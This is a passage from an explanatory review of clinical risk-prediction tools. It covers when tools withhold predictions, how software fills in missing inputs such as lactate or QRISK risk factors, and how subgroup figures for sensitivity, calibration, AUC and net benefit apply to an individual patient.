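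LaRocco and colleagues then asked survey respondents what the clinician should see when the agent withholds a prediction, and varied the reason for its low confidence. In the first scenario, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour one. They treat this as aleatoric uncertainty, although better drug trials might reduce it. The second scenario involved epistemic uncertainty, because patients with this profile were rare in the agent's training data.

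| Preferred display | Several drugs defensible | Patient's profile rare in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drug options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only (abstention) | 15.3% | 46.9% |

This change in preference makes sense because a list of reasonable drugs is useful when the choice is close, but confidence values mean little for a kind of patient the model has rarely seen. Even in the second scenario, fewer than half of the clinicians preferred abstention, and some wrote that they wanted both displays.

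The survey asked clinicians what they would like to see, but none of them treated a case with the recommendation hidden. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians had to decide after the tool deferred, and they missed treatment more often than they had without AI. Clinicians who prefer to see only the clinical data probably expect to judge it independently, as those in the experiment had confirmed they should, but they may not notice that the missing recommendation has influenced them.

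Abstention may be safer for prescribing than for pneumonia prediction, because an agent that asks a clinician to choose a drug has already indicated that the patient may need one. A missing pneumonia score gives no such prompt and is easier to mistake for good news. An experiment could test this by having clinicians choose drugs for both kinds of patients, with and without the agent's options.

### Who loses decision support

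Withholding can affect groups of patients unequally. A model often has more epistemic uncertainty about groups that were scarce in its development data, so a rule that hides uncertain predictions will hide more of the predictions for those groups. In an invented example, the tool withholds 10% of predictions in group A and 40% in group B. Clinicians recognise 70% of deteriorating patients when they see a reliable prediction and 50% when they see none. The table shows the share they would recognise in each group, depending on whether the uncertain predictions would have misled or helped them.

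| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading (40% recognised if shown): all shown | 67% | 58% | 9 points |
| Helpful (60% recognised if shown): all shown | 69% | 66% | 3 points |
| Uncertain predictions withheld | 68% | 62% | 6 points |

If the uncertain predictions are misleading, hiding them helps both groups and narrows the gap. If they are weaker than the others but still useful, hiding them removes support that group B needed, and the gap doubles. Clinicians may also do worse after a deferral than they would with no tool. If they recognised only 40% of deteriorating patients after a deferral, the figures would be 67% and 58%, the same as if the tool had shown misleading predictions.

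*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 2026) investigated this in a simulation. It used real outcomes and real triage and discharge decisions from the records of more than 400,000 emergency patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The researchers trained a realistic prediction model on these records. A second model, the auditor, suppressed predictions that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain.

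The researchers simulated the clinicians' responses. A simulated clinician always accepted the prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time otherwise. These rules applied only to predictions that the patient was worse off than the clinician had thought. The researchers also simulated an "oracle" model, which looked up the correct answer and gave it 95% of the time.

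The table gives the results with the realistic model. Each figure measures how well patients were ranked by risk, as in the bacteraemia study (0.5 is chance). The outcome was death or intensive care within 24 hours for triage, and a return to the emergency department within 30 days for discharge. The ranges cover three versions of the auditor.

| | Clinician alone | Model alone | Clinician, all predictions shown | Clinician, some suppressed |
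|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Withholding uncertain predictions worked better than showing every prediction when the clinicians outperformed the model, and worse when the model outperformed the clinicians. In both cases it mainly moved performance back towards that of the clinician alone. It clearly beat both alternatives only for discharge at Vanderbilt, where the best version gained less than 0.01 over the unaided clinician.

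To measure fairness, Brown and colleagues averaged the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate between two groups. If sensitivity differs by 10 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 6, the score is 8 points, and lower is fairer. They added the scores for race, age and gender. With the realistic model, withholding uncertain predictions was often fairer than showing every prediction. But where clinicians were better than the model, withholding was no fairer than leaving them to work alone. These results did not show the feared loss of support in one group, but the researchers did not test a systematically biased model, where the danger would be greatest.

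The simulation also could not detect the problem found in the respiratory failure experiment. When the auditor hid a prediction, the simulated clinician made the decision in the patient's record, so a missing prediction could never make anyone less likely to treat. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how users interpret a missing alert. They add that clinicians might learn to trust every alert that appears because it has passed the audit. If the patient population then changed and nobody updated the auditor, clinicians could receive wrong predictions and be less likely to question them.

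If the software shows only flags, a withheld prediction looks the same as a low risk unless a separate message marks it. Without that message, staff would have no reason to look more closely at the patients whose risk the model was least able to predict. Error rates alone would not show whether those patients came mostly from one group, but a hospital could find out by counting the withheld predictions in each group.

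## How do clinicians respond to missing or unreliable input data?

When a tool fills in a missing input, its risk estimate looks the same as one based on a complete record. Clinicians reading the ward patient's 16% risk can't tell that it depends partly on an estimated value unless a data-completeness notice appears beside it. If the tool withholds the prediction instead, they can at least see that something is missing.

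### Ways to handle a gap

The simplest way for software to handle a missing value is to withhold the score until someone enters the value. This keeps guesses out of the score, but a patient without a lactate result gets no score. Software can instead substitute a typical value, such as the average for all patients, or estimate the value from the patient's other data. For example, a fast pulse and low blood pressure might produce a higher estimate of lactate.

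Another option is to treat a missing result as information. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried, so a patient without a result is probably less ill than one who has had the test. A model can use this if its developers include "not measured" as a category. But if testing habits change, for example because the hospital starts testing every new admission, patients without a result become a different group and the old estimates no longer fit them. A missing result also reflects what staff thought some hours ago, so it doesn't account for a nurse's new concern about the patient.

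*Missing data was handled inconsistently in UK prediction models* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 models recommended by NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in the UK. When used in practice, 57% of the models required complete data and 43% allowed missing values. The most common approach in development and validation was to exclude patients with missing data, which a doctor cannot do when treating one of those patients. Only three models handled missing data consistently from development to use, so the published accuracy of the others may not apply to patients with incomplete records.

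### What QRISK does

The public QRISK website, which its owners say is not for clinical use, tells visitors to leave cholesterol, blood pressure and postcode blank if they do not know them. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, by Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), explains that the calculator replaces missing measurements with averages for the person's age, sex and ethnicity. *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* lists the other rules its researchers adopted to match QRISK3 in use:

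| Missing from the record | What the calculation assumes |
|---|---|
| Smoking status | Non-smoker |
| Ethnicity | White |
| Deprivation score for the person's area | The median score |
| A diagnosis, such as diabetes | The person does not have it |

What a doctor sees when data are missing depends on the software supplier. Skyline's *QRISK3 Calculator* does not produce a score without body mass index, systolic blood pressure and the cholesterol ratio (total cholesterol divided by HDL cholesterol). Of those three inputs, Full Health Medical's *QRISK®3* requires only the cholesterol ratio, and its documentation warns that the score uses "estimated data" if other items are blank. Vision's *QRISK2 CVD Risk Calculator*, which uses an earlier version of the model, fills in what it can from the patient's record and has an "Add Data" button for the rest. A button beside the empty field at least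 makes the next step obvious, while a general warning about estimated data does not identify the missing input or show how much it matters.

The patient records behind clinical predictions often have gaps. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) reports that general practices had recorded a cholesterol ratio for only 39.8% of women and 37.9% of men. About a quarter of patients had smoking status, blood pressure, body mass index and cholesterol ratio all recorded. Many of the patients were young adults with no particular reason to have a heart check, so gaps are probably less common when a doctor is considering a statin.

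Pate and colleagues estimated how much QRISK's use of averages for missing data affects individual scores. They built several QRISK-like models from English records and calculated risks for 200,000 men and 200,000 women. With their fullest model, they calculated the risks twice, once filling gaps with averages and once with values drawn from the range plausible for each patient. Among men whose risk was between 9% and 10% on a model with the same inputs as QRISK2, the middle 95% of risks on the fullest model ran from 5.1% to 13.7% with averages and from 4.6% to 15.8% with drawn values. For women, the range changed less, from 4.6–15.5% to 4.4–16.3%.

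Most of this spread therefore came from the choice of model. Missing data still affected which men reached the 10% threshold for a statin. Of the 158,036 men below 10% on the QRISK2-like model, the fullest model moved 1,953 to 10% or above when it filled gaps with averages, and 2,850 when it filled them with drawn values. Men with complete records had the same score both times, so the effect was larger among men with missing data than across the whole group. Pate and colleagues call the added uncertainty avoidable and advise doctors to measure every risk factor.

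Old results raise a similar problem. In *Cardiometabolic health, prescribed antipsychotics and health-related quality of life*, researchers calculated QRISK2 scores for people with schizophrenia and related disorders. They left out test results more than a year old, and the calculator replaced them with predicted values. A person's cholesterol result from 18 months ago may well be a better guide than the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. This would not be true of an old lactate result, because lactate changes too quickly.

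A notice about missing data would not alert clinicians to values that are present but wrong. The MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, reported errors in how SystmOne, a records system for general practices, matched codes to the inputs of its QRISK2 calculator. Some patients received scores that were too high or too low. In a letter reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, NHS England estimated that an average practice using the system might need to review up to about 100 patients.

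### The missing lactate

Suppose the software assigns the ward patient a lactate value of 1.5 millimoles per litre, and the model multiplies the odds of deterioration by 1.6 for each additional millimole per litre. A 16% risk means odds of 16 to 84, or 0.19. If the true lactate were 3.5, the odds would be 0.19 × 1.6 × 1.6, or 0.49, which is a risk of 33%. If it were 0.8, the risk would be 12%.

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Risk | Interval | Flag at 20%? |
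|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12% | 7% to 21% | No |
| 1.5 (filled in) | 16% | 9% to 27% | No |
| 3.5 | 33% | 20% to 49% | Yes |

(The intervals assume that the uncertainty about the model is equally large, on the log-odds scale, at each lactate value.)

The displayed interval, 9% to 27%, does not include the 33% that a high lactate would give. The interval comes from many versions of the model, all using a lactate of 1.5, so it leaves out any doubt about the lactate and would be the same if a laboratory had measured 1.5 that morning.

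Software could include that doubt by drawing a different plausible lactate value for each version. *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators* tests methods of this kind on SCORE2, another cardiovascular calculator, with data from 359 women at a hospital in Bern. These methods give each woman a distribution of risks instead of a single number. The researchers present the distribution as a first indication, not as a replacement for measuring the missing inputs.

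Drawing several possible values for the missing lactate can also correct the risk estimate. Suppose that of 100 patients like this one, 74 have a lactate of 0.8 and 26 have a lactate of 3.5. Their average lactate is 1.5, but their average risk is about 17.5%, because the high values raise the risk by more than the low values reduce it. The software would fill in 1.5 and show 16% for all of them.

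A notice that the lactate is missing would help the doctor decide what to do more than a wider interval would, even though the wider interval would reflect the uncertainty more accurately. The doctor can order the test, and its result replaces the three rows of the table with one. A result of 3.5 puts the patient well above the threshold, while 0.8 gives the doctor a better reason to leave things as they are. If the patient already looks confused and breathless, however, the nurse needs to call for help without waiting for the laboratory.

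The same notice would be useless for many other patients. If a patient's risk is 4% with the filled-in value, a lactate of 3.5 would raise it to only about 10%, still far below the threshold. Lactate is so often missing on ordinary wards that if a notice appeared for every gap, clinicians would soon click past the notices or order many unnecessary blood tests. It seems better to show a notice only when plausible values of the missing input would put the patient's risk on both sides of the threshold.

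### What clinicians say about poor data

Clinicians in acute care worry about the data that go into these tools. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11, six of them nurses. Interviewees often traced their doubts about AI to inconsistent documentation and sensor readings. An emergency physician said, "there's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs". One nurse said that you never know who entered the original information, and that seeing this would increase trust.

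Darla and colleagues conclude that poor data are a root cause of distrust. They connect this with their survey, in which 47% of respondents agreed that AI provides reliable insights and 79% saw risks in overreliance. Neither survey question covered data quality, so the explanation comes only from the interviews. Some interviewees were also talking about the data used to train a model, which a notice that a patient's lactate value is missing would not improve.

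*Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with five cardiac critical care clinicians at a children's hospital. The clinicians discussed a model that uses bedside monitor readings to predict cardiac arrest within the next ten minutes. Four of the five said they gave its output less weight when they knew of a problem with data collection, such as a lead that had fallen off the patient. All five wanted to know which raw data had caused a change in the predicted risk or its uncertainty.

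The clinicians also said that a rising risk would always make them reassess the patient, however uncertain the prediction was. Harrigan and colleagues had expected trust to depend on the amount of uncertainty, but concluded that it may matter more whether clinicians can see where the uncertainty comes from. This is plausible, since a nurse can fix a loose lead but not a wide uncertainty band. However, the three sketches shown to the clinicians differed only in how they drew the amount of uncertainty, and none displayed its sources, so the conclusion depends on what five people said they wanted.

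Both studies are small, and neither observed anyone using a completeness notice. Darla and colleagues used mock alerts and a hypothetical patient, while Harrigan and colleagues used hand-drawn sketches of a model that was not yet in clinical use. A clinician who asks to see the source of a problem might still ignore it during a night shift. Reattaching a lead is also easier than obtaining a lactate result on an ordinary ward, so ward clinicians may not be as ready to act as the critical-care clinicians were.

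### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary a data-completeness notice and measure whether clinicians order the missing test, rely on the tool more appropriately or make better decisions. Related evidence is also scarce. Gray and colleagues reviewed 130 tools and found only one whose developers had tested how an explicit statement of uncertainty, in this case an "unsure" output, affected decisions.

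A useful trial would show clinicians the same patients with the same risk estimates and randomly vary the notice about missing data. One group would see no notice. Another would see a general message that some inputs were estimated, and a third would see that the lactate was missing, what value the software had used instead, and that the risk could be from 12% to 33%. Clinicians could then order the test, see the result and an updated estimate, and decide what to do.

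Some patients in the trial should have a missing input that could change the decision, and others a missing input that could not. A good notice would increase testing in the first group and not change it in the second. If testing rose equally in both, the notice would only be making clinicians order more tests. The trial should also include both patients whose true lactate is high and patients whose true lactate is normal, so that researchers can see whether clinicians wrongly dismiss correct estimates.

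Researchers could detect a change in test ordering with far fewer decisions than a change in accuracy. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in ordering from 30% to 45%, they would need about 160 independent decisions in each of two groups. If 26% of the additional tests revealed a high lactate and each of those results led to a better decision, accuracy would rise by only about 4 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 70% to 74% would take nearly 2,000 decisions per group. Including more patients with a high lactate would reduce that number, but the trial would then overstate the benefit on an ordinary ward. A trial using written cases also could not measure whether extra tests delay care for other patients, so hospitals would eventually need to compare whole wards with and without the notice.

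### Patients with thin records

People who rarely see a doctor have fewer measurements on record, so software has to fill in more of their inputs. In the QRISK3 data, practices had recorded blood pressure for 82.8% of women but only 68.3% of men. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues excluded the 0.4% of patients without a deprivation score, including some who had moved to newly built houses and others who were homeless or had no permanent address.

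Filling in missing data with a default value can bias predictions in a consistent direction for a whole group. *Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention* used records without ethnicity and calculated every QRISK2 score as if the patient were white. According to the paper, this underestimates risk for people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background and overestimates it for people of black Caribbean background and for black African and Chinese men. If a notice showed that ethnicity was missing, the doctor could easily act on it by asking the patient.

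Notices about missing data will appear more often for patients with thin records, and whether this helps them depends on how staff respond. These patients benefit most if staff order the missing tests, but if staff simply give the estimate less weight, they lose decision support, much as they would if the tool withheld their predictions. A trial should therefore report test ordering and how much staff rely on the estimate separately for patients with thin and full records.

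Some of the sparsest records will produce no missing-data warning. QRISK treats any unrecorded condition as absent, so a man with undiagnosed diabetes counts as not having it, and no field is left empty to trigger a warning. A man who has avoided doctors for ten years can have a diagnosis list that looks complete and healthy, and his doctor will find the gap only by asking when he was last checked.

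## What does a subgroup figure say about the patient at hand?

The ward patient's risk estimate also came with an equity caveat that the model performs worse in this patient's group. Unlike the notice about the missing lactate, this caveat is about how the model performed on other people, and a clinician has to work out what it means for this patient.

That depends on what "worse" means. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 measures of fairness in 42 papers, and 48 of them compare some aspect of performance between groups. The main ones call for different responses:

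| What is worse in the group | What it means | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The tool misses more of the patients who deteriorate | Take less comfort from the absence of a flag |
| Specificity | The tool flags more of the patients who stay stable | Expect more false alarms |
| Calibration | The risk estimates are too high or too low | Correct the estimate |
| Ranking (AUC) | The tool is worse at putting patients in order of risk | None for a single patient |
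| Amount of testing | Nobody knows how well the tool performs | Treat its performance as unknown |

### When no flag appears

In a hypothetical example, a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 patients each. In both groups 10% of patients deteriorate and the tool's specificity is 85%, but its sensitivity is 80% in one group and 64% in the other.

| | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 64% |
|---|---|---|
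| Deteriorating patients flagged | 80 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Stable patients flagged | 135 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Risk among flagged patients | 80 of 215 (37%) | 64 of 199 (32%) |
| Risk among unflagged patients | 20 of 785 (2.5%) | 36 of 801 (4.5%) |

A flag means almost the same thing in both groups, so a nurse should respond to it in the same way. But among unflagged patients, the risk is nearly twice as high in the group where the tool is less sensitive. A warning about low sensitivity therefore matters most when the tool raises no flag, and software that opens a window only for flagged patients would show the warning for the wrong patients.

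Lower specificity, by contrast, mainly changes the risk among flagged patients. If sensitivity stayed at 80% and specificity fell from 85% to 75%, the risk among flagged patients would drop from 37% to 26%, while the risk among unflagged patients would rise only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.9%.

An unflagged patient's risk also depends on how common deterioration is in their group. If only 5% of the second group deteriorated, the tool would miss 18 of 50 cases, and those 18 would be among about 826 unflagged patients, a risk of 2.2%. That is slightly lower than the risk for an unflagged patient in the group with 80% sensitivity.

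### Does the 16% need correcting?

The 4.5% is an average over all unflagged patients in the group. The clinician knows more than that about the ward patient, whose estimate is 16%. It is tempting to reason that a tool that misses more patients in a group must be underestimating their risk, and to move the 16% upwards. But a tool can have low sensitivity in a group even if all its estimates there are right, as in this invented example:

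| Predicted risk | Group A: patients (number who deteriorate) | Group B: patients (number who deteriorate) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 (80) | 160 (64) |
| 16% | 0 | 200 (32) |
| 2.5% | 800 (20) | 0 |
| 0.6% | 0 | 640 (4) |

With a threshold of 20%, the tool flags only the patients with a predicted risk of 40%, so its sensitivity is 80% in group A and 64% in group B. It misses a larger share of the patients who deteriorate in group B because more of them had a moderate risk beforehand. Of the 200 patients in group B with a prediction of 16%, 16% deteriorate, so raising their estimates would make them too high.

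*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose health differs. A model that makes the best use of its inputs and of group membership is calibrated in every group, but its sensitivity and specificity may still differ between groups. Unequal sensitivity is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model, though it does mean that the tool misses a larger share of true cases in some groups than in others.

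Unlike low sensitivity, poor calibration shows which way a clinician should adjust the estimate. If outcomes in the patient's group are 1.4 times as frequent as the model predicts, a rough correction raises a 16% estimate to about 22% (16 × 1.4), which is above the 20% threshold.

The correction is rough because the ratio of 1.4 is an average over the whole group. The model might be accurate for patients near 16% and badly wrong for those at higher risk. Multiplying also fails for high risks, since it would turn 80% into 112%. Statisticians usually adjust the odds instead, which gives much the same answer for a risk as low as 16%.

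The ratio may also be uncertain. Suppose it comes from 28 deteriorations where the model predicted 20. The 95% interval for the ratio then runs from about 0.9 to 2.0, so the corrected risk could range from 15% to 32%. With so few events, the clinician can't be sure the estimate needs raising.

Good calibration overall does not rule out errors of this kind. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* describes a model of low blood sodium in older adults whose developers had already corrected its average prediction. Among people aged 65 to 69, the outcome was still only about two thirds as common as predicted, because one overall correction can't match every group's starting risk. (The outcome was so rare that the error was tiny in absolute terms.)

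A calibration check also depends on what the records count as the outcome. Matos and colleagues describe a US model that underestimated the health needs of Black patients because it used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, and Black patients had less access to care. Comparing predicted with actual costs could not have revealed the problem.

### Why a difference in AUC gives no instruction

The ranking measure given earlier for eCARTv5 and the bacteraemia model is usually called the area under the curve, or AUC. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so it cannot show whether 16% is too high or too low.

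The AUC does not show in which group the tool misses more patients. In the invented example, the AUC is 0.83 in group A and 0.88 in group B, even though sensitivity is lower in group B. The tool ranks patients better in group B because it separates the 640 patients at very low risk from everyone else.

A model's measured ability to rank patients by risk can also differ between groups when its average calibration does not. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports an AUC of 0.712 for Black patients and 0.689 for White patients, a difference that could be due to chance. In both groups the number of outcomes matched the number predicted, so on average neither group's estimates needed correcting.

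*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) argues that when the mix of patients changes, a model typically keeps its calibration or its AUC, but not both. In prognosis, the inputs usually come before the outcome and help to cause it. If two groups differ only in how common the risk factors are, calibration holds and the AUC changes. In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings. If two groups differ only in how common the disease is, the AUC holds and calibration fails. A diagnostic tool could therefore have the same AUC in every group but give estimates that need correcting in some.

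*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high AUC can be misleading. The study examined a model that predicts whether patients will still be filling opioid prescriptions three to six months after surgery. Fewer than 5% of the 24,040 patients were Black. The researchers expected the model to do worse for Black patients, but its AUC was 0.93 for them and 0.86 for White patients.

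The researchers attribute the difference to risk varying more among the Black patients. Ranking patients by risk is easy when a group includes many people at very low and very high risk, but hard, even for a good model, when everyone's risk is similar. To test this explanation, they matched each Black patient with one or two White patients with similar characteristics. Among the matched White patients, the AUC was 0.88 or 0.89, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

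Matching closed between a third and a half of the gap. It also shrank the group of White patients, which by itself makes a difference harder to detect. With one match per Black patient, the 95% interval for the White patients' AUC ran from 0.83 to 0.94. These results support a more modest claim than Ladhania and colleagues' conclusion that patient characteristics are enough to explain much of the gap. They also suggest that the wider spread of risk reflects earlier inequalities, for instance in access to care, but the researchers accept that matching can't prove this.

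The model had a higher AUC in Black patients than in White patients, but a lower specificity. Among patients who did not go on to persistent opioid use, Black patients were more likely to be flagged than White patients, possibly because persistent use was more common among Black patients (26% compared with 20%). A hospital that checked only the AUC would have concluded that the model served Black patients especially well.

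### How many events lie behind the figure?

Suppose the 64% sensitivity in the ward patient's group came from a validation study in which the tool flagged 16 of 25 deteriorating patients. The 95% interval is about 45% to 80%, so the tool might be as sensitive in this group as in the other one, or it might miss more than half of the cases.

A group with only 25 events may not look small. If 10% of patients deteriorate, it contains about 250 patients. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), who tested *KAISEN*, their method for checking clinical models, on synthetic data, stress that the number of patients with the outcome in the smaller group limits a comparison of sensitivity. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 64%, a study would need about 120 deteriorating patients in each group, or about 1,200 patients per group at the same 10% rate.

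A missing caveat is not good evidence that the model performs equally well across groups. Roy and colleagues point out that a check may find no disparity because none exists, because it looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the printed output is the same in all three cases. A check can also find a disparity that doesn't exist. A study that tests 20 groups in which the model performs equally well will, on average, find one "significant" difference by chance.

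Small numbers are a serious problem in a study of the Deterioration Index, a ward score sold by the records company Epic and used in hundreds of hospitals. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, tested it on 13,918 stays in eight hospitals in the US Midwest, where staff could not see the scores. They divided the index's performance in each group by its performance in a reference group, so a ratio below 1 means worse performance:

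| Group (compared with) | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native (White) | 0.64 | Close to 1 | Above 1 |
| Black (White) | 1.21 | 0.97 | Above 1 |
| Under 60 (60 or over) | 0.56 | 1.56 | Above 1 |

In each row, the index compares well on one measure and poorly on another. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, it ranked risk at least as well as for White patients but detected a much smaller share of those who deteriorated. For patients under 60, a high score was more trustworthy than in older patients, but a low score was probably less reassuring than the index's sensitivity in older patients would suggest.

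Byrd and colleagues also added the three ratios together, and by that measure performance was 14% worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. A sum is a poor guide to caring for an individual patient. Patients under 60 would score slightly better than older patients because their high positive predictive value offsets the lowest sensitivity in the table, but a high positive predictive value doesn't help patients who are never flagged.

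American Indian and Alaska Native patients deteriorated during only 33 stays. If the index had detected half of the deteriorating White patients, a ratio of 0.64 would mean that it missed about six more of these 33 cases than it would have at the same detection rate. Byrd and colleagues call their subgroup results exploratory.

They also warn that the difference may come from the hospitals rather than the index. Their definition of deterioration included transfer to intensive care, which depends on staff as well as illness, and the hospitals might have transferred White patients sooner. Differences in care could distort these figures, but this one seems likely to produce the opposite of the difference they found. Patients who wait longer for a transfer would tend to be sicker by then and have reached higher scores, which would raise sensitivity in their group.

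### A measure closer to the decision

Sensitivity and specificity leave open whether a tool does more good than harm in a group. Net benefit combines them, using the threshold to weigh false alarms against justified ones. With N patients and a threshold of t, it is:

(true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / N

At a 20% threshold, each false alarm cancels a quarter of a justified one. In the first example, the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 80 − 135/4, or 46, where sensitivity is 80%, and 64 − 135/4, or 30, where it is 64%. The tool is worth about a third less in the second group. But flagging nobody would score 0 and flagging everybody would score −125, so a clinician who responded to the caveat by ignoring the tool would make things worse. (This assumes that staff act on every flag and would otherwise do nothing, which is unfair to the staff.)

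Net benefit has a drawback for comparing groups. If nobody receives treatment, it is 0 in every group, even when one group has far more disease. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore put the burden of disease back into the formula:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

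The first part is the share of the group who would avoid the outcome anyway. The second part is what the tool adds. λ is how well the treatment works, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete cure). A group in which nobody suffers from the disease would score 1.

They tried this on a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years, using data from 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large health study. People with a predicted risk above 15% would join a lifestyle programme, and λ was 0.58 because such a programme had reduced diabetes by 58% in a trial. The table gives the scores per 10,000 people for a model that included ethnicity.

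| Ethnic group | Nobody joins | Model decides who joins | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The Asian group gained most but still had the lowest score, because the model removed only a small part of a large difference in health. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian, Black and other groups, and it reduced the Asian group's gain by 32 points, more than half. Subgroup net benefit measured how much benefit these patients would lose from the underestimate, which calibration had already revealed.

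The measure is still uncommon, and it was the only one of the 63 in Matos and colleagues' review that dealt with clinical usefulness. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, is no substitute for it. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* found that retraining a model of prolonged opioid use improved its AUC, but the benefit remained uneven across groups.

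Adding up net benefit across groups can also mislead when some groups gain more from treatment than others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, imagine two equally large groups with the same threshold, in which treating a sick patient adds 60 points of quality of life in one group and 45 in the other. Overall net benefit favours using the model over treating everyone. But the model misses more patients in the group that gains more from treatment, and when Wang and colleagues count the points directly, treating everyone is better by only 0.01 points per person. The example shows that a reversal is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Subgroup net benefit has the same weakness if the harm of untreated disease differs between groups.

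Wang and colleagues recommend looking at the groups separately when such differences are likely. They also cite Vickers and colleagues, who would instead start with the whole population and want compelling evidence before drawing different conclusions for different groups, because each group often has little data. Both positions are reasonable for a hospital choosing a tool, but neither changes the ward patient's 16%, because net benefit is also an average over a group.

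### Which group does the patient belong to?

Every patient belongs to several groups. The validation of eCARTv5 gave one AUC for women and another for people aged 65 to 78. A 70-year-old woman belongs to both groups, but neither AUC measures how well the model performs for 70-year-old women, and their average doesn't either.

The obvious remedy is to test the combinations, but when Byrd and colleagues tried this, they found that many combinations contained few patients or none. Two sexes, two age bands, the seven racial categories they list and three categories of ethnicity make 84 combinations. Of the 1,436 stays with deterioration, 1,195 were by White patients, which leaves an average of about three for each of the 72 combinations in the other racial categories. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest concentrating on groups, including combined ones, with a known history of poorer health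 or care.

Demographic subgroups may not be the most informative ones. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026), in *Fairboard*, tested 18 models that outline brain tumours on scans. The type and grade of the tumour and the extent of surgery predicted accuracy better than the patient's age or sex did. Outlining a tumour is very different from predicting deterioration, but a tool that predicts deterioration on a ward might also be less accurate for patients who have had surgery or have kidney failure. A report broken down only by age, sex and ethnicity would not show this.

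Some patients have no recorded ethnicity. In Byrd and colleagues' study, patients had chosen not to disclose it in 1,271 stays, about five times the number of stays by American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The index did worst for this group on the combined measure (19% worse), and it was the only group with a lower AUC than its reference group. Asking these patients again may not help, since they had already declined to answer. It is also unclear what they have in common, and Byrd and colleagues suggest studying whether such patients have a distinct pattern of illness.

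### Adjusting for race at the bedside

A clinician who learns that a tool performs worse in Black patients would usually be wrong to respond by adding a few points to every Black patient's risk, though whether clinicians respond to such warnings at all is a question for experiments. If the warning concerns sensitivity or AUC, it gives no reason to change the estimate. If it concerns calibration, the tool may either overestimate or underestimate risk. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, found that average predicted and observed risk differed by 2.4 percentage points in Black patients and by 3.0 points in the opposite direction in patients of other or unknown race. Raising the predicted risk for both groups would have made the estimates worse for one of them.

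The model may also already account for ethnicity, as QRISK3 does. If its developers have multiplied a group's estimates by 1.4 and a doctor then does so again, a patient whose true risk is 16% is given an estimate of 22% and treated unnecessarily.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should include ethnicity. Including it helped the groups with the most disease in the diabetes example, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues cite other studies with similar results. They also cite critics who object that such models treat race as a biological fact and can build existing bias into care. Where a correction is justified, developers are much better placed to make it than a doctor on a ward round, because they can estimate it from thousands of patients, check that it works in new ones and document it.

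A clinician who knows why a tool performs poorly for a subgroup can do more about it. Roy and colleagues cite a study of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Reassuring readings of 92% or more despite a true level below 88% were three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. A ward tool that uses these readings would underestimate the risk for some of those patients. If a Black patient looks breathless but has a normal reading, the doctor can order an arterial blood test, which measures the oxygen directly, instead of guessing at a correction for race.

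## Do clinicians act on warnings about unequal performance?

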